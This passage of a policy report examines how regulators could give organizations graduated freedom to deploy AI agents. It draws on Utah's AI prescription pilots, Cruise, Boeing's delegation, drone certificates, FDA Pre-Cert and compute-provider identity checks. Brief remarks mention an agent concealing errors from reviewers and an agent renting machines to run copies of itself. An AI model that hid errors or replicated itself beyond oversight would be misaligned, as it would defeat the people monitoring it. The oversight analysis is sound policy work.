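Utah already loosens limits on AI products as a company builds a record, and it assesses the company before granting any relief. The state's Office of AI Policy, acting with the agency that regulates a field, can relax a state rule for one company's AI product for up to 12 months and can extend this twice. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the company must demonstrate technical expertise, enough money to meet its obligations and an effective plan for monitoring risks. On the office's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the company also describes its record with AI or healthcare products and how it would return to an earlier phase if results worsened. These requirements mostly concern competence and accountability, and barely address intent.

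In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a doctor. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same review intervals, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports more frequent reviews, daily in the second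 stage and a weekly sample in the third.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state also requires that the AI miss no "hard stops", the rules that make it block a case or pass it to a person, for instance when the patient is pregnant. If Nolla misses a benchmark, it stays at its current stage.

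Nolla can lose autonomy faster than it gains it. The company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then return to reviewing every prescription. The prospect of losing autonomy gives the company a reason to keep quiet about an incident. Utah's office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Regulators in other fields withdraw permissions too, as California did when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits in 2023.

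A good record does not widen the range of treatments. Nolla's AI may prescribe only certain creams and gels to adults without severe acne, and its agreement rules out oral drugs at every stage. Utah does not fully control the limit, because a state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, questioned in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

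The numbers of patients are too small to reveal rare errors. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 prescriptions and each patient receives one prescription. It would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 patients without a serious error, and about a 61 percent chance of getting through 500. If it made no serious errors in 500 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That may be good enough for acne creams, whose harms are usually mild, but not for heart drugs.

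Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure, because physicians disagree with each other. Doctronic, another company in Utah's program, uses AI to renew prescriptions. In its first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician withheld approval, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. Whether an AI meets a 95 percent standard may therefore depend partly on who reviews it.

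The state also learns more from Nolla's record about the AI than about the company's monitoring. While two physicians approve everything, the state can see how often they disagree with the AI, but not whether one physician, reading cases up to a week old, would notice a mistake in time. The 10 percent sample in the last stage will contain only about a tenth of the errors, which could be enough to detect a general decline in quality but not a small rise in serious errors. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and serious errors rose from one to five per 1,000, the sample would contain about one serious error every two months.

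Doctronic's pilot has been more controversial. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter in April 2026 urging the state to suspend it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state let the pilot continue. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses that a short record of normal use might never have revealed.

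The state has since made Doctronic's limit harder to raise. The company could originally apply to leave the first phase after filling 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of AI Policy now requires 250 within each group of medicines before that group can advance. This requirement is sensible because success with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence about antidepressants. The office has also removed two drugs from the approved list.

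A company might also change the product after earning its looser limit. In commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello calls this "scope creep" and warns that vendors may alter an accepted tool without the original level of scrutiny. The certificate that Feng and colleagues propose would lapse whenever the agent's specifications or environment changed, with a faster review for minor updates.

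### One agent at two organizations

The following illustrative schedule combines parts of these schemes and applies to the agent from the running example. Suppose tests support a maximum that lets the agent renew low-risk medicines at the same dose without prior approval, as long as a clinician reviews each renewal within a day. The agent may never start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, whatever the deployer's record.

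| Limit | What the agent may do | Evidence that raises an organization to this limit | Event that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Suggest appointments, which staff then book | Verified identity and a lawful purpose | Deliberate misuse, which ends access |
| Approval first | Book appointments alone and draft renewals, each of which a clinician approves | A clinician and someone able to switch off the agent on every shift, plus insurance | A shift without either person, or lapsed insurance |
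| Review afterwards | Also renew low-risk medicines alone | At most three serious errors in 1,000 drafted renewals, and staff who find all 59 errors planted by an auditor | A missed daily review, a missed planted error in a later test, or serious harm to a patient |

The hospital group starts at "approval first", assuming it has insurance and a clinician on each shift. The new firm starts at "advice only" because nobody there monitors the agent. The firm can reach the hospital group's starting limit by assigning the necessary people and buying insurance, even though it is small and has no track record.

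Moving to "review afterwards" requires evidence about both the agent and the staff. The agent is allowed three errors rather than zero because an agent that averages one serious error per 1,000 renewals would fail a zero-error test about 63 percent of the time.

Real errors are too rare to show quickly how well staff catch them, but an auditor can put 59 fake renewals containing errors into the review queue within weeks and stop them before they reach a pharmacy. Staff who catch only 95 percent of errors would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding all 59. To measure how staff perform under the looser limit, the auditor should run this test during a trial of the daily review, while other clinicians still approve every renewal. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and even then the test shows little about how well staff catch errors that an agent conceals.

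Suppose the hospital group passes and its agent prepares 40 renewals overnight. At 2 a.m. the group learns that nobody will be available to review them the next day. Its limit falls to "approval first" and the version number changes. The software connected to the pharmacy then rejects all 40 until a clinician approves them. The new firm's limit stays the same, because the problem is the hospital group's staffing. A new model or tool would return both organizations to "advice only" until testers had examined the changed agent.

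The schedule leaves out a final stage like Nolla's, in which physicians read only a sample. If the hospital group's staff read a random tenth of renewals, they would find at most a tenth of the errors. If pharmacists and patients caught 60 percent of the rest, as in the earlier example, about 0.36 serious errors per 1,000 renewals would go uncaught, compared with 0.4 at a firm that monitors nothing. The hospital group would lose almost all of the advantage that earned it the looser limit.

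## Operator licences in driving, aviation and medical software

Several regulators already give some organizations more freedom than others with the same kind of machine. In Europe, a drone company can qualify to approve its own flights. In the United States, Boeing employees approve much of the work on Boeing aircraft on the government's behalf. The schemes differ most in how much the regulator still checks. Investigators found that delegation to Boeing contributed to the flawed approval of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

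### Britain's tests for self-driving companies

Britain plans to judge both the car and the companies behind it. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires a self-driving car to be able to travel safely and legally, in specified places and conditions, without anyone watching the road ready to intervene. To help them assess this, ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

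A company must also take responsibility for how each car drives, as its "authorised self-driving entity". If the car can travel with nobody in a position to take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. The entity's role resembles a developer's and the operator's resembles a deployer's, though one company can do both.

The rules for both roles must aim to secure companies of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to do the job. This is nearly the same list as intent, accountability and competence. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, suggests what regulators might look at. Its main suggestions for the two roles, taken together, are:

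| Requirement | Possible evidence | What it mostly assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Good repute | Criminal convictions, professional discipline, references, and whether the applicant has misled regulators anywhere in the world | Intent |
| Good financial standing | Past insolvency, debts and court judgments, audited accounts, credit ratings | Accountability |
| Competence | A documented safety management system with named responsibilities, and compliance with earlier rules and licences | Competence |

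The department does not want to discourage new companies, so it would consider an overdraft or an insurance policy in place of cash reserves. The repute requirement is harder to adapt for them. The four-month-old firm in the running example has never misled a regulator, but it may never have dealt with one, so its clean record is weak evidence of honesty.

A company can lose its authorization easily, at least on paper. The minister may suspend or withdraw it if the company breaches a requirement, if the car commits a traffic infraction, or if the car stops passing the self-driving test in any of the places or conditions the authorization covers. The minister can also suspend it on suspicion while investigating.

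Such broad powers give companies a reason to hide bad news, and the Act tries to counter this with criminal penalties. Giving false safety information, or withholding information the law requires, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have warned of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Regulators can require a company to nominate a person who answers for its information. A senior manager who agreed to the deception shares the company's guilt, as does the nominated person unless they took all reasonable precautions.

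No company has yet faced these tests. Ministers can't authorize any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, and a consultation on the principles ran until September 9, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The operator licence is still being designed. The government had planned to put the whole Act into effect by 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*, but it had not formally responded to the call for evidence when Simmons & Simmons published *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

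One part of the Act has been in operation since May 15, 2026, when companies became able to apply for permits to carry passengers, including in trials with no safety driver. But Uber and the British developer Wayve did not use this route when they launched London's first robotaxi service on September 3. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that they licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which need a licensed driver who stays legally responsible throughout. At that point no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. Britain's test of an organization's trustworthiness is the most explicit of any scheme here, but there is no evidence yet about whether it works.

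### What Cruise told California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially. By the autumn of 2023, two companies, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, had permission to run driverless taxis in San Francisco.

On October 2, 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Engineers Cruise later hired found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it would normally pull over.

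The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, on two grounds (California DMV, 2023). One of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian after a crash, which suggested that its cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash. Cruise had also failed to disclose the dragging when it met officials the next morning. According to the DMV, the video its staff saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. It treated the omission as a danger in itself because it could not evaluate the cars properly without the facts.

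Cruise disputed that it had meant to hide anything. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to the findings, which Cruise published, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials, including some who attended. Those who attended planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly, but the employees didn't describe what it showed. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of an intent to deceive. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

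In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to a federal crime. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the company had sent the national road safety regulator a written account of the crash that left out the dragging. It gave the regulator the full video the same day, but did not correct the account in another report ten days after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and report on its compliance for three years, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge.

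The law firm's conclusion and the admission can both be true, because the firm's finding about intent concerned the meetings, while the charge concerned the written report. At first, it hardly mattered to the DMV whether Cruise had been dishonest or incompetent. Either way, the DMV was judging the safety of the cars without the most important fact about the crash until another agency told it about the dragging. The difference matters more when a company wants its permit back. Training and better procedures may fix incompetence, but an authority that suspects dishonesty would probably want different people in charge. Cruise did replace its chief executive and several other leaders, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

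The suspension shows how permission can depend on the organization. It applied only to Cruise, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported, so Waymo kept operating. It also covered Cruise's permit for driverless testing, even though the car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit. The suspension had no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but its cars had to stay off the road in the meantime.

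### California's rules since Cruise

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company with ordinary-sized cars must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them commercially. For heavy trucks, each figure is 500,000 miles.

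These distances are too short to reveal rare dangers. If a company completed 100,000 miles without a serious crash, its true rate could still be as high as about one every 33,000 miles, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles. The mileage rule can expose cars that drive badly, but the DMV has to judge the risk of a fatal crash from other evidence.

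Most of that evidence comes from a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it. The company must also prove that it could pay damages, for example with insurance or a bond. If it later makes any of seven kinds of change to the service, such as altering the level of automation or even the days of operation, it needs a modified permit and must submit more evidence.

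Two other changes address weaknesses that the Cruise case exposed. The DMV now depends less on a company's own account of a single crash, because police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and companies must report a wider range of failures, including cars that get stuck. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. Previously, its main response to a serious concern was to suspend or revoke the permit. It still has wide discretion, because the rules say a deployed car must not pose an "unreasonable risk" but don't define the term.

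### Drone operators that approve their own flights

The European Union has gone further and lets some organizations make decisions that a regulator would otherwise make. Its Implementing Regulation 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no permission. Flights in the "specific" category, such as many beyond the pilot's sight, usually need authorization from the national aviation authority, which bases its decision on the operator's risk assessment. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, including passenger flights, and has requirements similar to those for crewed aircraft.

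An organization with a light unmanned aircraft system (UAS) operator certificate can authorize some or all of its own flights in the specific category. To get one, it must have a safety management system, an accountable manager, and a manual that describes its procedures and who is responsible for them. The authority therefore assesses how well the organization judges risk and no longer has to judge each new type of flight itself.

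The authority decides how much freedom each certificate gives its holder. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance describes three levels of freedom. The narrowest certificate lets the holder fly standard types of mission without submitting a declaration. A broader one lets the holder approve flights for which the agency has already published a risk assessment. The broadest lets the holder approve any flight in the specific category, though the holder must still assess the risk and keep records that inspectors can examine.

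The certificate has no expiry date, but the authority can restrict, suspend or revoke it. The holder needs approval for any significant change to its safety management system and can't transfer the certificate to another company. These are sensible protections, because a company can keep its name and record after the people who earned them have left.

The most important limit is that no certificate lets a company approve flights in the certified category. If the hospital group in the running example had an equivalent certificate, it might add another blood pressure drug to its agent's list after assessing the risk itself, but it could not add opioids.

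The scheme has applied since the end of 2020 without a scandal comparable to Cruise's. That is only mild evidence in its favor, because most drones are small and even a badly run operator is unlikely to cause a disaster. Regulators also seem to have published little on whether certificate holders have fewer accidents than other operators.

### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a similar idea with medical software. It normally reviews a device before sale, but software companies may update their products every few weeks. In 2017 it began the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, to test whether it could assess the company once and then review each product more quickly.

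The FDA chose nine participants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It appraised them on five "excellence principles": patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. Staff visited the companies or met them remotely, and asked how they managed risks, tested software, controlled changes and supervised suppliers.

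The pilot's final report, the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), says that staff identified 250 measures companies might track, in nine groups that included complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad update). Staff learned more about a company from measures showing how well a process worked over time than from written procedures alone. Companies differed in maturity. Some could show that they followed their procedures, while others could point to occasions when a measure had led them to make a device safer.

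The five principles did not include a company's financial strength. Pear Therapeutics, which made apps for treating addiction and insomnia, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the pilot ended. A bankrupt company can't be relied on to maintain its software or compensate patients, even if the software is safe.

The nine companies gained no freedom, because every real application still went through the usual review. The FDA built mock applications from the appraisals and compared them with the normal ones. In 2022 it concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law.

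Some of the legal problems were mundane. A US agency needs special clearance to ask ten or more people or companies for the same information, so the FDA limited the pilot to nine participants. It also limited the pilot to a pathway for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device, and few suitable products came up. It couldn't make participants supply anything that wasn't already legally required.

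A deeper problem was that American law classifies devices, not their makers. When the FDA admits a new kind of device through this pathway, it sets special conditions that also apply to any equivalent device another company sells later. If it had set conditions suited to a trusted participant, a company it had never appraised could have used them too. A scheme for AI agents would have the same problem if a trusted hospital's permission became the standard for everyone who used the same agent.

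New legislation could fix these legal problems, and the FDA asked for it. But the report also gives a reason for caution unrelated to the law. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for every moderate-risk device, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. It was not yet ready to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The sepsis model described earlier suggests that a good company can still make a product that does not work on patients.

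The appraisals were also too vague to support decisions. The FDA had deliberately begun without fixed criteria so that it could learn which ones mattered. When its reviewers tried using appraisals to assess past applications, a short summary raised more questions than it answered. They preferred either a plain statement that the company was certified or a full report they could examine in detail. A plain statement saves the most work, but reviewers would have to trust a judgment they can't check.

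### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on people in the aviation industry to check that aircraft meet its rules, because it does not have enough engineers to do all the checking itself. For many years it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to do this work. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let Boeing select the employees who would act for the FAA. These employees reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people came to work under the authorization, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

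To qualify, a company must show that it has suitable experience, enough qualified people and an FAA-approved procedures manual. It can then determine that designs meet the rules and issue some certificates itself. This is valuable to manufacturers because waiting for a government engineer can delay an aircraft worth billions of dollars in sales. The FAA can restrict or withdraw the authorization, but it could hardly certify Boeing's aircraft without it.

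The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had a new flight control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings set off MCAS before a Lion Air crash in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, examined the approval and reported in October 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to judge independently whether Boeing was testing it properly. Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete system, and Boeing didn't update some of them after it made MCAS more powerful. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.

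*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

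Boeing had some warning from a 2016 internal survey of its delegates, in which 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The problem extended beyond the delegation unit. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training MAX pilots would need, and the manuals left out MCAS as a result.

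Delegation alone was not to blame. The FAA relied on industry engineers for decades while flying became much safer, and the committee found failures by the FAA's own managers, who sometimes sided with Boeing over their technical staff. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in December 2020. But the FAA must now approve the individuals Boeing selects, and it must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of a critical system. The law also forbids managers to interfere with employees acting for the FAA.

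In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This arrangement is clever because it lets the FAA compare the two sets of inspections. If FAA inspectors keep finding defects in their weeks that Boeing's inspectors don't find in theirs, the FAA will have good reason to doubt Boeing's inspections.

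### Why some schemes held up better

The most important difference is probably whether an outsider still examines the features most likely to kill someone. European drone operators can approve many of their own flights, but never the most dangerous kind. Under Britain's Act, even a company with a perfect reputation would need a car that passes the self-driving test. The FDA decided it could not give up clinical and cybersecurity reviews. The FAA, in contrast, approved a novel system that it did not properly understand and that could override a pilot. An authority for AI agents should therefore avoid delegating its judgment of a model's most dangerous abilities, even to a company with an excellent record.

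Regulators also need a source of information that the company doesn't control. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, yet the DMV found out from another agency. The FAA's own representatives at Boeing were among the people who knew about the simulator test. A rule requiring the hospital group to report serious errors would have the same weakness. The authority would learn more if the agent's software sent it the logs directly and pharmacies reported the mistakes they caught.

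A reviewer whose employer controls their pay and promotion may hesitate to report a problem. If clinicians at the hospital group check the agent's renewals on the authority's behalf, they should be able to contact the authority without going through a manager, and the group should need the authority's consent to remove them from the role. The new firm has only a dozen employees, so whoever checked the agent would probably work beside the person who wanted it to do more, and could not easily be this independent. The authority could ask the firm to hire an outside clinician to do the checks.

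A regulator whose only penalty is cancelling a permission may wait too long to act, especially if many people depend on the company, as airlines and their passengers depend on Boeing. California's newer powers allow a more proportionate response. If the hospital group missed several errors on night shifts, for example, the authority could stop its agent from renewing prescriptions alone at night and leave the daytime limit unchanged.

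## Identity checks by compute providers

A compute provider bills by the hour for each chip, so its customers can't easily hide how much computation they use. It can also cut off their access at any time. Researchers and officials have therefore proposed that providers check who is renting large amounts of computing power.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

For decades, banks have had to identify their customers, and in 2023 Microsoft called for similar checks in AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) developed the idea into a detailed scheme. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

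Suppose a startup wants to rent 5,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. Together they could perform up to about 4 × 10^25 operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold near the amount used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10^25. The order would therefore trigger a full check:

1. The startup supplies proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider compares these with government registries.
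2. The startup names its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it or has substantial control over it. For each one, the provider records a date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number.
3. The startup describes in outline what it wants the computing power for, and who else will use it if it plans to sublet any.
4. The provider watches for use that doesn't fit the description, such as signs that a customer is training a model when it said it would only run one.
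5. The provider reports the startup to the government if it matches a high-risk profile. An owner might be on a sanctions list, for example, or the source of the company's money might be unclear.
6. The provider refuses service where the rules forbid it, and keeps records of what it supplied and refused so that investigators can use them later.

For customers whose compute purchases grow over time, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks. They also want providers to verify that every customer is a genuine legal entity, partly because an AI agent might one day try to rent machines to run copies of itself.

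These steps mostly concern intent and accountability, but Egan and Heim also allow for some checking of competence. If the government made safe development practices mandatory, a provider could ask customers to confirm that they follow those practices before renting them chips. The confirmation would be weak evidence by itself, since a cloud company's staff are poorly placed to check it.

The scheme would probably miss both organizations in the running example. Egan and Heim designed it for companies that train models, and left for later work the question of computation used to run them. The hospital group and the new firm would most likely use a developer's model through an account with the developer. The compute provider's customer would then be the developer. The provider might never learn that either organization existed, and only the developer's own account checks would cover them.

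### The proposed rule of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that resembled part of this scheme. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. The providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. American customers would have faced no new checks.

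Under one provision, the department could have exempted a provider from the identity checks for running a strong enough program to prevent abuse of its services. This would have rewarded the provider's good conduct but given its customers no additional freedom.

The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training, but he left in place the one that was the basis for the identity checks, which he had issued in 2021 during his first term. The proposal appears to have gone no further. The next big American rule on rented computing power was issued under export law instead.

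### The export rule of November 2026

Under American export controls, a Chinese company that couldn't legally import an advanced American chip could often rent the same chip in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that the controls didn't cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

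The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows the gap. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

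A chip's TPP combines its speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

If a chip supports several precisions, the one that gives the highest TPP counts. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

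A cluster of 760 H100s is small for a leading developer. Running at 40 percent of top speed, it would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time but could run a large number of agents.

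TPP measures speed, while Egan and Heim would have counted total operations. A speed threshold is easier to apply because the provider knows from the first day how many chips it is renting out. But a customer just below the threshold can keep computing for years without crossing it. Staying under the threshold by splitting a job between buildings is harder, because the rule adds up the computing power of data centers that are linked to work as a unit.

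If a data center starts serving one of these companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so when the rule came out must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

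Exporters and data centers must also investigate whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. They don't have to find out how careful the customer is. Suppose a Chinese hospital group and an American startup each rent 1,000 H100s from a data center in Japan. The hospital group's staff read every action its agents take, while the startup's staff read none. Only the hospital group's rental would require a license, because of where its parent company is headquartered. An official reviewing the application might consider the group's good monitoring, but the group would still have to apply.

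The location of a company's headquarters is a reasonable test for the rule's purpose. BIS wants to keep computing power away from rival militaries and intelligence services, which may find a careful customer more useful than a careless one. But an authority that wanted to prevent accidents with AI agents would learn almost nothing from this test.

The rule makes a similar distinction for five countries where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips there, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files the required reports.

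BIS also used the rule to rescind most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some models' weights, but the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts, including its worldwide controls on some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

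### When the data center has to earn approval

Validated end-user status, an older American program, does consider how well a company operates. It lets an approved foreign company receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers in certain countries.

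An August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile lists some of the conditions. The applicant needs a record of, or a credible plan for, meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards at large data centers, obeying export law, and respecting human rights. It must also have no ties to foreign military or intelligence users of concern. Accepting a plan in place of a record helps new companies, but it makes the test much easier to pass on paper.

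This program comes closer than the November rule to giving an organization more freedom because it is trustworthy. However, its security standards mainly protect the chips and the data center, so a building with excellent guards and background checks could still host an agent that nobody monitors. The program's present form is somewhat uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* revised this older program, so the framework's rescission in November 2026 probably removed some of these conditions.

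A January 2026 BIS rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) also requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. American officials can check the sales figures fairly easily, but they will find it much harder to see whether a buyer in China turns away a customer it would like to keep.

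### Checking what customers say

A provider can verify a company's name more easily than its plans. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks that the United States could put in place within about a year. They rated the likely effectiveness of four that concern the customer or its use of the chips:

| Check | What the checker looks for | Rating |
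|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC | Hidden owners and links to restricted companies, using corporate filings and other public records | Medium |
| Audit of KYC | Whether the exporter carried out its checks properly | Medium |
| Comparison with line of business | Whether the declared use fits what the customer normally does | Low |
| Audit of computing power supplied | How much capacity a cloud company gave to its customers | Medium |

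The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, but the low rating makes sense. If the new firm in the running example said it wanted chips to run a medical agent, the claim would fit its business, but the provider still wouldn't know whether anyone would read the agent's logs. Enhanced KYC has a different weakness. It screens a buyer before the sale, so it can't detect what the buyer does afterwards.

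Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site data center inspections highly for confirming where chips are, though inspections can fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used replica servers with fake serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

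BIS doesn't have enough money or staff to make such visits routine. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still not be enough. They propose giving much of the work to exporters and independent auditors. The government would first have to create a system for accrediting the auditors.

### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

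A customer that can't pass an identity check may hide behind a shell company, which exists on paper but does little or no business. To prevent this, governments that follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, have promised since 2003 to provide timely access to information about who owns shell companies. One of the researchers who tested that promise writes in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) that they were frustrated with existing measures of whether the policy worked.

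For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for others. In more than 7,400 emails, they asked for shell companies and recorded whether each firm demanded the identity documents that international rules require. Some emails seemed to come from ordinary customers, while others had signs of corruption or terrorist financing, offered extra money or mentioned the rules. Comparing the replies to different versions shows what influences a firm's behavior, which a survey of its written policies could not show.

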